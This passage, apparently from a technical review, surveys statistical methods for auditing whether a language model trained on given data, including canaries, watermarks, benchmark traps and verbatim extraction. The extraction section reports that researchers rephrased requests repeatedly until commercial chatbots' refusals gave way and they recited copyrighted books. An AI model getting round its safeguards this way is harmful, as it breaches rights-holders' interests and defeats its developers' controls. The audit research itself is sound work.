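The errors on OLMo 2 come from the held-out data. Its developers trained on the training split of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading benchmark. With the benchmarks' test splits as held-out data, LLM Dataset Inference flagged all three training splits for all three model sizes. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that training and test splits can differ in difficulty, style or construction. The three correct results on GSM8K are weak evidence that the method works, because it flagged every training split whether or not the developers had used it.

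The Polish models show the same pattern. For all eleven models, LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training split of the alignment data, which teaches a model what answers people prefer. Five of the eleven were base models that had not yet gone through alignment. An auditor can check for such false positives by running her test on models that cannot have trained on the suspect data.

LLM Dataset Inference also missed many real cases. It did not detect the training split of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in any of the seven medical models. Across all tasks, it detected 23 of the 48 datasets that had been in training and wrongly flagged 14 of the 96 that had not. Some of the misses may be due to the version Zarzecki and colleagues ran, which used four scores instead of 52 and fitted the weights on 250 texts per set. It also clipped outliers, which Maini and colleagues had found less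 reliable. This version detected nothing on web pages from the Pile, while the original version had a p-value below 0.001 with a larger model.

With 2,000 documents from each part of the Pile, post-hoc dataset inference had too little text for its generator to write good endings. A text-only classifier recognised the generated endings with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, so the membership scores could add little. The test detected none of the 16 training sets and wrongly flagged four of the 16 held-out sets, so it was correct on 12 of 32.

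Zarzecki and colleagues then repeated the test with synthetic texts that Zhao and colleagues had released. These texts came from generators trained on nearly all of each part. The text-only AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct answers rose to 23. The test produced no false positives but still missed nine of the 16 training sets. Few benchmarks contain enough text to train such a generator, and GSM8K's test split was too small to run the method at all.

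CoDeC could not distinguish a dataset's training split from its held-out split. For web pages from the Pile, its scores were 0.86 to 0.88 on the training portion and 0.84 to 0.86 on the held-out portion. On GSM8K's training split, the score fell from 0.86 for the smallest OLMo 2 model to 0.17 for the largest, although all the models had trained on it. Averaged over many datasets, the scores were highest for pretraining data and lowest for benchmarks that the developers used only for evaluation. CoDeC may therefore indicate how familiar a model is with a kind of text, but it provides no p-value or error rate.

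Zarzecki and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 for both tests that produce p-values, although Zhao and colleagues had used 0.05. They chose 0.1 partly because the post-hoc method gave high p-values for members. At that threshold, even a valid test flags one in ten non-member datasets, and four of Zhao and colleagues' 16 non-member sets would have been false positives.

Zarzecki and colleagues also tested models whose training data are not public. On GSM8K, LLM Dataset Inference flagged Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 but not Google's Gemma 3, from which they infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on the benchmark's training split. Comparing models on the same texts is a sensible use of the test because any difference between the splits is the same for every model. But that difference can affect some models more than others, and the test often fails to detect training that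 did occur.

### Checking and correcting the held-out set

An auditor without randomly held-out data can check her comparison set, choose a better one, or adjust for differences between the comparison and suspect data. Each approach replaces the assumption of exchangeability with a different one.

| Approach | Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline as a gate | The model's scores do not depend on any difference that the text classifier misses | A bad comparison set passes, and the test may accuse an innocent developer |
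| Texts from either side of a cutoff | Only membership changes at that date | Changes over time look like training |
| Nuisance-controlled probing | Surface differences affect the model's layers in the same way in the real comparison and in a comparison of non-members | The result is biased in an unknown direction |
| Propensity adjustment | A classifier estimates correctly how likely each text is to belong to each group, and the groups overlap | Differences it misses look like training; without overlap there is no usable result |
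| Score transport | Similar non-members have similar scores in both groups, and the held-out texts cover the whole range of suspect texts | The correction is often too small, which exaggerates the evidence |

**Blind baselines.** The auditor stops if a blind classifier, which sees only the text, can separate the two sets. *Excess Separability* gives no verdict on WikiMIA because the classifier separated the dataset's two halves with a balanced accuracy of about 0.86. For GitHub code and Wikipedia articles from the Pile's splits, the accuracy was 0.49 to 0.52, so the test went ahead.

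Official test splits need this check as well. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) examined iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs whose test split is nominally from the same distribution as the training data. Classifiers told training and test photographs apart with an AUC of up to 0.85.

Passing the gate is weaker evidence than failing it. With 1,000 texts on each side, a measured AUC of 0.50 is compatible with a true value of 0.52. Training once on a document might raise the AUC of the plain loss only to about 0.51, so a difference too small for the gate to detect could be as large as the effect of training. The gate also cannot detect dependence between texts. The blogger's posts would have passed with an AUC of 0.52 and still produced a false positive.

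**Texts around a cutoff.** Maini and colleagues found that Min-K% separated the Pile's held-out Wikipedia articles from articles written after 2023 with an AUC of 0.7, although neither group was in Pythia's training data. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff differ less, but there are fewer of them. With 200 papers on each side, the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.029 under the null hypothesis, so an effect of 0.02 would be hard to distinguish from chance. The auditor can check the design by comparing two adjacent months after the cutoff, since training cannot explain any difference between them.

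**Nuisance-controlled probing.** The first version of the test in *Excess Separability* took the accuracy of a classifier based on the model's activations and subtracted the accuracy of one based on surface features, such as length and punctuation. In simulations with no contamination, the false positive rate ranged from 3% to 99%, depending only on how many surface features the auditor included.

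The revised method measures how accuracy changes from layer to layer, which cancels out the surface classifier's accuracy. It then subtracts the changes measured for two groups of non-members chosen to differ in some surface feature. The auditor needs twice as many reference texts as suspect texts because half are used for this second comparison. In simulations, choosing a poor surface feature reduced the test's power from 83% to 45% but did not increase false positives.

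The correction was very noisy on a real model, which Oren and colleagues had deliberately trained on a randomly chosen part of a benchmark called PIQA, holding out the rest. With 50 copies in the training data, the method found nothing. With seven copies, one of two tests gave a p-value of 0.0075, but the amount subtracted varied more between random splits of the reference texts than the test statistic varied under the null hypothesis. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. The order test, by contrast, easily detects benchmarks with 50 copies in the training data.

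**Propensity adjustment.** Cebere and colleagues measure how much a released model reveals about its training data without retraining the model. They start with texts known to be in the training data and texts known not to be, so their method does not by itself determine whether a developer used a dataset. But they face the same problem, because the two groups of texts differ in more than membership.

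Like Even and colleagues, they train a separate classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that a text belongs to the member group. This classifier must not use the audited model's losses or activations, or it would attribute real effects of training to the text. An attack then guesses which texts are members, and the audit keeps each correct guess only with probability

b(x) = min{π(x) / (1 − π(x)), (1 − π(x)) / π(x)}

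The audit keeps fewer of the guesses that are easier to make from the text alone. If π(x) is 0.5, the text gives no evidence either way, and the audit always keeps the guess. If π(x) is 0.8, it keeps a quarter of such guesses, and at 0.99 only about 1%.

The result is a lower bound on μ, a measure of leakage. When μ is 1, telling whether a record was in the training data is at least as hard as telling which of two normal distributions, one standard deviation apart, produced a single number. For a GPT-2 model after 150 passes over its fine-tuning data, with synthetic texts as non-members, the uncorrected bound was 1.86. The correction lowered it by more than half, to between 0.67 and 0.76, depending on the classifier that estimated π(x).

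When the groups barely overlap, the method detects no leakage. Some researchers have compared emails from the company Enron, which are in the Pile, with emails from a spam collection. Classifiers distinguish the two with an AUC of about 0.98, and the corrected bound is zero. This failure is safe only if the classifier finds the differences between the groups. If the classifier overestimates the overlap, the audit counts the remaining difference as leakage.

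An auditor could adapt the idea to a suspect dataset by treating the dataset as the member group. Under the null hypothesis, the model's scores cannot improve on guesses based on π(x). If the auditor keeps each correct guess with probability (1 + b(x))/2, the chance that she guesses correctly and keeps the guess is at most one half for every text, so she can compare the total she keeps with fair coin flips. When π(x) is 0.8, for example, the best guess is right 80% of the time and she keeps 62.5% of the correct guesses, which gives a chance of one half. Cebere and colleagues did not test this use, which would require an accurate π(x) for whole documents.

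**Score transport.** *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining* (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the scores instead of discarding guesses. A separate pretrained model converts each example into a vector that represents its content. The method uses the available non-members to learn how the membership score depends on this vector, then predicts the scores that non-members would have if their content resembled the members'. For example, if mathematics papers have lower losses than biology papers and the member group contains more mathematics, the predicted losses are lower on average than the non-members' actual losses.

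Yang and colleagues checked these predictions on real non-members from the same distribution as the members, which an auditor would not have. Their actual membership scores either roughly matched the predictions or were higher. When the scores were higher, an auditor would mistake the remaining gap for an effect of training.

The method adds a safety margin for prediction error. It sorts the non-members by their similarity to the members, learns the relationship from the least similar ones, and uses it to predict the scores of the most similar ones. These predictions can be checked against the actual scores. Repeating this with groups that are different distances apart shows how the error grows with distance. The method then subtracts a high estimate of the error at the distance between the non-members and the members.

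The two versions of the method gave bounds on μ of 1.37 and 1.39 for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on scientific papers from February 2023, with papers from February 2026 as non-members. Properly matched non-members gave a bound of 1.49. On photographs with strongly altered brightness, the uncorrected bound was 1.51 and the corrected bound was 0.42, compared with 0.76 for matched non-members.

The safety margin is large enough only if the error in the real comparison is no larger than in the trial comparisons. An auditor would need matched non-members to check this, and she doesn't have them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee under assumptions that can realistically be verified. They also recommend reporting the larger of the two corrected bounds, which removes some of the caution the margin was meant to provide.

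## Random canaries, natural identifiers, watermarks and verbatim extraction

Reweighting a poor comparison set replaces one uncertain assumption with another. An auditor can avoid most of this problem if someone made a random choice before training, because the alternatives not chosen then form an ideal comparison set. A data owner can make such a choice deliberately by hiding a random string in her articles. Some texts also contain random strings for unrelated reasons, such as the hashes programmers use to identify files.

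### A canary test by hand

Suppose a newspaper wants to be able to tell later whether a developer trained on its articles.

1. It generates 1,000 random strings of 80 characters and draws one of them.
2. It deposits the list and the result of the draw with a notary.
3. It adds the drawn string to its articles, in a part of the web page that browsers don't display. It never publishes the other 999.
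4. After a developer releases a model, it computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them.

If the published string has the fourth-lowest loss, the p-value is 4/1000, or 0.004. If the newspaper decided beforehand to accuse the developer whenever the string ranks among the lowest ten, its false positive rate is at most 1% by the rank lemma, whatever else was in the training data. The p-value can't go below 0.001 with 1,000 strings, but a longer list lowers that limit and requires only more computing time.

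The notary matters because otherwise the owner could write the list after seeing the losses and ensure that her string had the lowest one. The string must also carry no useful information. Zhang and colleagues point out that random-looking text that only a crawler is likely to read will not influence what other people write, so it avoids the problem with Harry Potter's name.

A newspaper with ten sections could draw a separate string for each and use the worst of the ten ranks as its test statistic. If every string ranks in the best 30% of its own list, the p-value is 0.3¹⁰, or 6 × 10⁻⁶, even if no single string is significant on its own. But each string would then appear in only a tenth of the articles, and models memorize a string much better when it is repeated often in the training data.

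### How many repetitions a trap needs

Mapmakers used to add invented streets to their maps to catch copyists. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried the same with books in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, working with the developers of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. Existing methods could barely detect ordinary books in this model's training data, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52.

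They generated nonsense passages, or traps, with another language model and inserted one into each of several thousand public-domain books, repeating it at 1 to 1,000 random places. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing these traps from similar passages they had never used. The score is the model's loss divided by a reference model's loss.

| Copies in the book | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
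|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.521 | 0.639 |
| 1,000 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.748 |

The training run covered each book twice, so the most frequent traps appeared 2,000 times. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the experiment. Adding that much text to a printed novel would be impractical, but an online publisher could spread hidden copies over many pages. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a standard web crawler picks up text from an invisible page element.

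With one trap, even an AUC of 0.748 is weak evidence, but a publisher can pool several traps. With 25 traps and 25 unused passages, that AUC is 3.0 standard deviations above chance in a Mann–Whitney test, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. With 100 copies of each trap instead of 1,000, the typical p-value would be about 0.05.

Among the longest and most repeated traps, those with less predictable wording were also easier to detect. The AUC rose from about 0.65 for passages that the reference model predicted easily to about 0.8 for those it predicted least well.

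### Data watermarks

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) made the random draw part of the method. The owner picks a secret random seed that determines how she alters all her documents before publishing them. She later compares the model's loss on her version with its loss on versions made from other seeds.

They tried two kinds of alteration. The first appends the same random string to every document. The second replaces some letters with Unicode lookalikes, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". Readers don't notice the change, but a tokenizer breaks the altered word into different, rarer pieces. The lookalike method works better when the seed picks replacements separately for each word than when it replaces a letter everywhere. When several owners used this method, their watermarks weakened each other, because the training data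 then contained most of the possible spellings of common words. Random strings from different owners did not interfere with each other.

In models with 70 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, adding the string to more than about 200 documents helped little, because the loss on it was already close to its minimum. Lengthening the string continued to help, because the loss is an average over the string's tokens and averaging over more tokens reduces the random variation among the alternatives. With more training data, the watermark became harder to detect in a 70-million-parameter model, but the loss on the watermark hardly changed in a 410-million-parameter model.

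Wei and colleagues tested a much larger model, BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and a largely public training set. They looked in the training set for cryptographic hashes, which are random-looking strings of letters and digits that a program computes from a file. They then compared BLOOM's loss on each hash with its loss on newly generated strings of the same format.

Hashes that occurred more than 90 times were reliably at least two standard deviations below the average of the alternatives. Some 128-character hashes were more than ten standard deviations below it after 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100 for a result that strong. Two long hashes that occurred many times gave weak results because most of the copies were in the same document. An owner should therefore spread a watermark over many documents.

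These numbers are far below the 1,000 copies in the book experiment, but BLOOM has about 135 times as many parameters as CroissantLLM and was trained on roughly an eighth as many tokens. An owner can't tell from either figure how many copies she needs for future models.

The p-value in this method is the share of alternatives with a lower loss than the published version. An auditor should add one to the numerator and denominator of that share, as in a permutation test. Wei and colleagues describe strong results in standard deviations, but the random draw supports only the rank-based p-value.

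### Deduplication and filtering

Developers often remove duplicates before training. Comparing whole documents leaves a trap in place because the articles around each copy differ, but searching for repeated passages will probably delete all but one copy. Meeus and colleagues consider passage searches less common because running them on terabytes of text takes a lot of computation. They also report that the usual quality filters, based on simple rules or on how predictable the text is, did not affect their traps.

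In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) made traps harder to deduplicate by changing a few tokens in each copy. Replacing four tokens lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87. Spreading the replacements out, so that no two copies share a long exact passage, worked about as well and makes a deduplication program very unlikely to find the copies.

A developer who suspects watermarks can convert lookalike letters to their ordinary forms, which removes the Unicode version completely, and could filter out strings that look random. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes watermarks that describe invented things in ordinary prose, which makes them harder to filter out. The owner can test for them without token probabilities by asking the finished chatbot factual questions. However, readers may believe a plausible invention and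 repeat it elsewhere, so the model could learn it without training on the owner's documents. This is much less likely with a meaningless string.

### Natural identifiers

Canaries don't work for text that is already public. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026), Rossi, Marek and colleagues therefore look for random strings that the text already contains, such as hashes, cryptocurrency addresses and the long ID numbers in Java programs. Anyone can generate more strings in the same format.

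1. Search the suspect dataset for such strings and remove duplicates. Discard any that a text-only classifier can distinguish from generated ones, such as a string containing "0123456789".
2. For each remaining string, generate 127 others of the same type, with the same pattern of capital and lower-case letters, and insert each into the same surrounding text.
3. Compute several membership scores for all 128 versions. Combine the scores with a classifier trained on the other groups of strings, so that it never sees the group it is scoring.
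4. Rank the real string among the 128. If the developer didn't train on the dataset, all ranks are equally likely.
5. Use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the ranks of, for example, 100 real strings are spread evenly. Reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.01.

Rossi and colleagues tested three Pythia models on eight training sets drawn from the Pile, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on seven parts of its training data, Dolma. They used 100 identifiers per set.

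| Model | p-values for training data | p-values for held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.0001 to 0.0031 | 0.28 and 0.82 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 0.0001 to 0.0002 | 0.08 and 0.61 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.0001 | 0.07 and 0.96 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.0001 to 0.0003 | 0.90 |

The test detected all 31 training sets and gave no false positives in the seven held-out checks. But even if the seven checks were independent, zero errors would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to 35%. The checks also overlap, since about two-thirds of the identifiers in the Pile's held-out data come from GitHub, which is the other held-out set. The argument for the test's validity therefore rests much more on the randomness of the strings than on these checks.

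The results on training data are also puzzling. With the largest Pythia model, the loss alone separated real from generated strings with an AUC of 0.72 on GitHub and 0.50 on Stack Exchange, yet the p-value was higher for GitHub (0.0031 against 0.0001). On OLMo's training data, no single score had an AUC above 0.52. A p-value of 0.0001 from 100 ranks requires a gap of about 0.22 between the observed distribution and an even one, so the classifier must have separated the strings much better than any single score did. Rossi and colleagues' only control for OLMo had 85 identifiers from mathematics and code, which does little to rule out an unintended difference between real and generated strings on ordinary web pages.

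Such differences can cause false positives. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately generated strings with the wrong letter case, the p-value for data the model had never seen was about 10⁻⁵⁴. With the correct generator it was 0.98. Strings that were one or two characters too long or too short did much less harm.

Training the classifier on other groups also makes the ranks slightly dependent. Suppose there are two halves and one score, and the classifier must learn from each half whether real strings score higher or lower. If chance differences in the two halves point the same way, the classifier exaggerates both differences. In this simplest case, a two-sided test of the average rank at a nominal 1% level would reject about 2% of the time.

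Some of the reported p-values are also smaller than the ranks allow. If each of the 100 real strings ranked first among 128, the exact p-value would be about 10⁻²¹¹. Rossi and colleagues report several below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for fine-tuned models, probably because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov formula treats ranks as continuous. The discrepancy makes no practical difference for p-values this small, but it is another reason not to take them literally.

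The method works only where identifiers are common. Rossi and colleagues found 13,182 of them in the Pile's training data from GitHub but only 15 in its legal documents and one in its Project Gutenberg books. For GSM8K, they created substitutes by changing the numbers in each mathematics problem and updating the answer. For example, Natalia sells clips to 46 friends instead of 48. They fine-tuned a model on one version of each of 100 problems and detected the training with a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. However, people chose the numbers in the original benchmark, and if they preferred round or familiar ones, a model could assign higher probability to the published versions without having trained on them.

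### When the same hash appears elsewhere

Hashes are random, but people copy them, so a hash that identifies one version of a program can appear on GitHub, in bug reports and in the notes for the next release. Wei and colleagues mention an extreme case, the hash of an empty file, which appears in error messages all over the Internet. A model that learned a hash from a bug report will rank it first even if the developer never used the suspect dataset.

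Because the string is random, we can tell that the model's preference for it is not a coincidence, but we can't tell which page caused it. Removing duplicates within the suspect dataset does not help. With 100 identifiers, about 16 that the model memorised from other sites are enough to produce a p-value below 0.01.

An auditor can search public web crawls for each identifier and keep only those found nowhere else. This makes it less likely that the model saw the identifier in another source, but it can't rule out private copies. A hidden canary has the same weakness if someone reposts the whole page. But the owner can put a different string on each site or in each licensed copy, and the string that ranks first indicates which version leaked.

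A developer can limit all of these tests with differential privacy, a way of training that restricts how much any one record can influence the model. The restriction has a strength ε, with smaller values protecting more. Rossi and colleagues prove that the real string then ranks first among c candidates with a probability of at most

e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε)

With 128 candidates and an ε of 1, the bound is 2.1%, compared with 0.8% by chance. It applies if ε covers all copies of the string together.

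### Watermark radioactivity

Some vendors watermark the text their chatbots write so that they can recognise it later. According to *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026), Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude already use watermarks that affect the choice of tokens. In a common version, the vendor combines a secret key with the last few tokens, called the window, to select a "green" part of the vocabulary. The chatbot then chooses green tokens more often than it otherwise would.

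If another company trains on this text, its model becomes slightly more likely to predict the same tokens. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call this effect radioactivity and test for it by counting green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green after every window and the model's predictions don't depend on the key, the number of green tokens among N predictions follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.25. For 10,000 predictions, the expected number is 2,500 with a standard deviation of 43, so 2,700 green tokens would give a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

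Each window has its own green list, so the model can show a preference for green tokens only after windows that appeared in its training data. If the vendor can get the other model's token predictions, it runs watermarked text through that model and scores the most likely next tokens. If the vendor can get only text, it prompts the model with similar questions and scores the answers, ignoring windows that rarely occur in the vendor's own watermarked text.

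Sander and colleagues had a Llama 2 chatbot write 100,000 watermarked instructions and answers, then fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures with different shares of them. For each p-value, the table lists a share of watermarked data that was enough to reach it.

| | The vendor kept the texts it sold | The vendor has only other watermarked texts |
|---|---|---|
| Access to token predictions | 1% (p below 10⁻³⁰) | 5% (p below 10⁻⁵) |
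| Access to generated text only | 1% (p below 10⁻¹⁰) | 10% (p below 10⁻⁵) |

A second round of fine-tuning on human-written text weakened the evidence but did not remove it, raising the typical p-value in one test from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. Longer windows also make detection harder because fewer of them recur. When only generated text was available, increasing the window from one token to four raised the typical p-value from about 10⁻⁴⁴ to 0.04.

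The binomial calculation treats every scored token as an independent coin flip. Suppose the model writes "on the other hand" 1,000 times and "hand" happens to be green after "the other". The calculation would count 1,000 successes, even though the key set the colour only once. The test must therefore count each combination of window and token only once.

This rule is not sufficient if the prompt is watermarked. Even a model that never trained on watermarked text often repeats phrases from its prompt, and those phrases are disproportionately green. For these clean models, the average p-value with text-only access was below 10⁻³⁰, when it should have been 0.5. Sander and colleagues fixed this by ignoring any window that had already appeared in the prompt, which raised the average to 0.42. With access to token predictions, a similar rule raised the average from 0.05 to 0.46.

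A significant result does not show how the other company got the text. Its employees might have queried the chatbot, or they might have collected answers that users had posted online.

### Tests for benchmark owners

The order test by Oren and colleagues relies on the order of a benchmark's questions, which benchmark owners often randomize anyway. Three newer methods add random choices that remain in the data even if the developer shuffles the questions.

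*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes a test in which a language model rephrases each benchmark question several times, using a different watermark key each time. The benchmark's owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. She later uses a paired test to compare the probabilities that a suspect model assigns to the public and private versions. If she chose the public version at random, the false positive rate equals the test's significance level, apart from any error in the test's normal approximation. This guarantee fails if she published the best-written version, because a model may assign higher probability to good writing even without having trained on that version. Rastogi and colleagues detected four benchmarks that occurred only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of its tokens.

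Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, rewrite benchmark questions with a watermarked model and apply the radioactivity test, which again gives a binomial p-value. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens. When contamination had raised the ARC-Easy score by five percentage points, the p-value was 0.001.

DyePack, by Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), needs only the model's answers. The owner adds several groups of extra questions to the benchmark. All questions in a group contain the same unusual phrase, and the owner draws one answer letter at random to be "correct" for the whole group. With ten possible letters, a model that never trained on the benchmark has a one in ten chance of favouring the drawn letter in any group. If the owner uses eight groups and flags a model that matches in at least seven, her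 false positive rate is

8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁷

or 0.000073%, the bound that Cheng and colleagues state for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They detected every contaminated model they tested. A developer who notices the strange questions can delete them and still train on the rest, and the test would then find nothing.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* uses training order to test whether one model descends from another. Models predict texts from late in training better than texts from early on. If another company's model also does better on the texts that came late in a developer's training run, it probably descends from hers. The test gives exact p-values if she shuffled her training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases.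 The test can show that someone reused her model, but not that a company that trained its own model from scratch used the same documents.

### Verbatim extraction as a test

If a chatbot recites three pages of a novel, nobody asks for a p-value. The reasoning is still statistical, because a model that never trained on the passage would have to produce it by chance. Zhang and colleagues express this as

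FPR ≲ |P| / |U|

where |P| is the number of prompts the auditor tries and |U| is the number of plausible continuations, on the assumption that all of them are about equally likely. Neither number is easy to determine, but the formula indicates what makes a recitation convincing.

**Length and entropy.** Suppose a model that never saw a passage would give each correct token a probability of about 0.2. The chance that it produces 50 correct tokens in a row is 0.2⁵⁰, or about 10⁻³⁵. For a standard software licence, the probability per token might be 0.95, which raises the chance to about 8%. Reproducing 50 tokens of a licence is therefore weak evidence that the model was trained on it.

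A model will repeat a random string if the prompt contains it, and it will continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8". The auditor should use a prompt that neither includes the target text nor leaves only one sensible continuation. The opening of a news article is usually acceptable, since the article could continue in many ways.

Making a million attempts multiplies the chance of an accidental match by up to a million. This hardly matters if the chance on a single attempt was 10⁻³⁵, but it matters for short or predictable passages. An auditor who reports only her best match should also report how many prompts she tried.

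**Control texts.** The assumption that continuations are equally likely is rough, so the auditor should apply the same procedure to comparable texts that the model can't have seen, such as recent or unpublished books. If the procedure also "extracts" passages from those, her criterion for a match is too loose. Controls don't rule out that the model learned a passage from quotations elsewhere. The first line of a famous novel is on thousands of websites, so a model can recite it without having trained on the book. Long passages from throughout a book, including ones nobody quotes, are much harder to explain this way, although they could still come from a pirated copy on a website.

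Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured extraction without generating any text. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, passages with a probability above one half covered 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 4.4% for the largest model of the first Llama generation. A probability of one half over 50 tokens requires an average of about 0.986 per token, far higher than a model would reach on ordinary prose it had not memorized. Cooper and colleagues later got Llama 3.1 70B to generate nearly the whole book from its first few tokens.

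Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did the same with commercial chatbots in *Extracting books from production language models*. They asked each chatbot to continue the opening of a book, kept asking it to go on, and measured the share of the book it reproduced in long, nearly verbatim blocks. For the first Harry Potter book, this was 76.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% for xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers altered the request many times until one version got past the safeguards. Claude then reproduced up to 95.8% of a book. GPT-4.1 needed about 20 times as many attempts and soon refused to continue, after 4.0% of the book in one case.

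### Why failure to extract proves little

The 4% extracted from GPT-4.1 reflects its refusals as well as what it memorized, so it is weak evidence of how much of the book the model could reproduce. Vendors can also block output that matches known texts, which makes extraction fail even if the model has memorized them.

Most training texts can't be extracted, even from models without safeguards. Cooper and colleagues found that the largest open models had not memorised most of the books tested. Extraction was impractical even for the texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack rated most likely to be members of the training set. Models usually reproduce only text that appears many times in their training data, and a novel with few readers may appear there only once.

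The auditor may also stop sampling too early. If a model produces a passage once in 1,000 attempts, 100 attempts will miss it 90% of the time. With access to token probabilities, she can directly compute the model's chance of producing the passage, as Cooper and colleagues did, but only for the prompts she tries.

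## Controlling errors across many documents

Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 documents, of which 100 are members. Her test has 5% power and a 1% false positive rate, so she should expect to flag 5 members and 99 non-members. About 95% of the documents she flags would be non-members, even though both rates are accurate.

The power would have to be about 900 times the false positive rate for nine out of ten accusations to be correct, and here it is five times. If half of the documents were members, nine times would be enough.

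### Three claims and their error rates

| Claim | Error to limit | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained on this document | The false positive rate for that document | A rank-based p-value |
| The developer trained on some of this collection | The false positive rate of one test on the whole collection | A permutation test on pooled scores |
| The developer trained on the documents on this list | The chance of any false entry, or the expected share of false entries | Bonferroni, or Benjamini–Hochberg |

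An auditor has to choose her claim before she sees the scores. If she tests 10,000 books and then accuses the developer of training on the one with the lowest p-value, she can't treat that p-value as if she had tested only one book. Even if the developer trained on none of the 10,000, about ten would have a p-value of 0.001 or less.

The Bonferroni method divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With m documents and a 5% limit, the auditor makes an accusation about a document only if its p-value is at most 0.05/m. The chance of at least one false accusation is then at most m × 0.05/m, or 5%, regardless of how the p-values depend on each other. This suits a publisher for whom a single false accusation would be very damaging, but it finds few of the documents that were in the training data when the evidence on each is weak.

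### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged documents that the model was not trained on, counted as zero when no documents are flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate below a chosen level q.

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank r with the limit r × q/m.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit, and list every document up to that rank.

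Here is the procedure for ten documents with q at 10%.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.080 | 0.06 | No |
| 7 | 0.280 | 0.07 | No |
| 8 | 0.450 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 | 0.710 | 0.09 | No |
| 10 | 0.930 | 0.10 | No |

The fifth-ranked p-value is the last one within its limit, so the auditor lists the first five documents, including the third, even though its p-value is above its own limit. Bonferroni at the same 10% level would list only the first two, and a plain p-value cutoff of 0.10 would list six.

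The limits come from estimating the share of false entries in the list. Among ten non-members, an average of about 10 × 0.047 = 0.47 would have p-values of 0.047 or less. Five documents have p-values that low, so the estimated share is 0.47/5, or 9.4%. With the 10,000 documents above, 100 p-values of 0.01 or less would be expected by chance, and the auditor would observe about 104. The estimated share is then 96%, so the procedure would almost certainly not list those documents.

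The 10% is an average over repeated audits, and the share of false entries on any particular list can be much higher. If the collection contains no members, every entry on every list is false, but the procedure produces a list in at most 10% of audits.

### Sharing a comparison set

An auditor usually ranks all her suspect documents against the same comparison set, which makes their p-values dependent. If the comparison texts happen to have low membership scores, every suspect document ranks higher and all the p-values are too small. Bates and colleagues show that the p-values of any two non-members have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of comparison texts. With 99 texts this is only about 0.01, but it applies to every pair, so the effect adds up when a test pools thousands of p-values.

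The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid under this dependence. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the condition it needs, which is that a higher p-value for one non-member never makes low p-values for the other documents more likely. Bates and colleagues prove that p-values from a shared comparison set meet this condition when the non-members and comparison texts are independent draws from one distribution. The false discovery rate is then at most q times the share of non-members in the collection.

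Like the guarantee for a single rank-based p-value, this guarantee holds on average over possible comparison sets. Bates and colleagues construct larger p-values that give a stronger guarantee. Making them valid for 90% of comparison sets of 1,000 texts raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

A small comparison set doesn't raise the false discovery rate, but it can leave the list empty. To list k documents, the auditor needs k p-values of at most kq/m, and no p-value can be below 1/(n + 1). She therefore needs roughly

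n ≈ m / (q × k)

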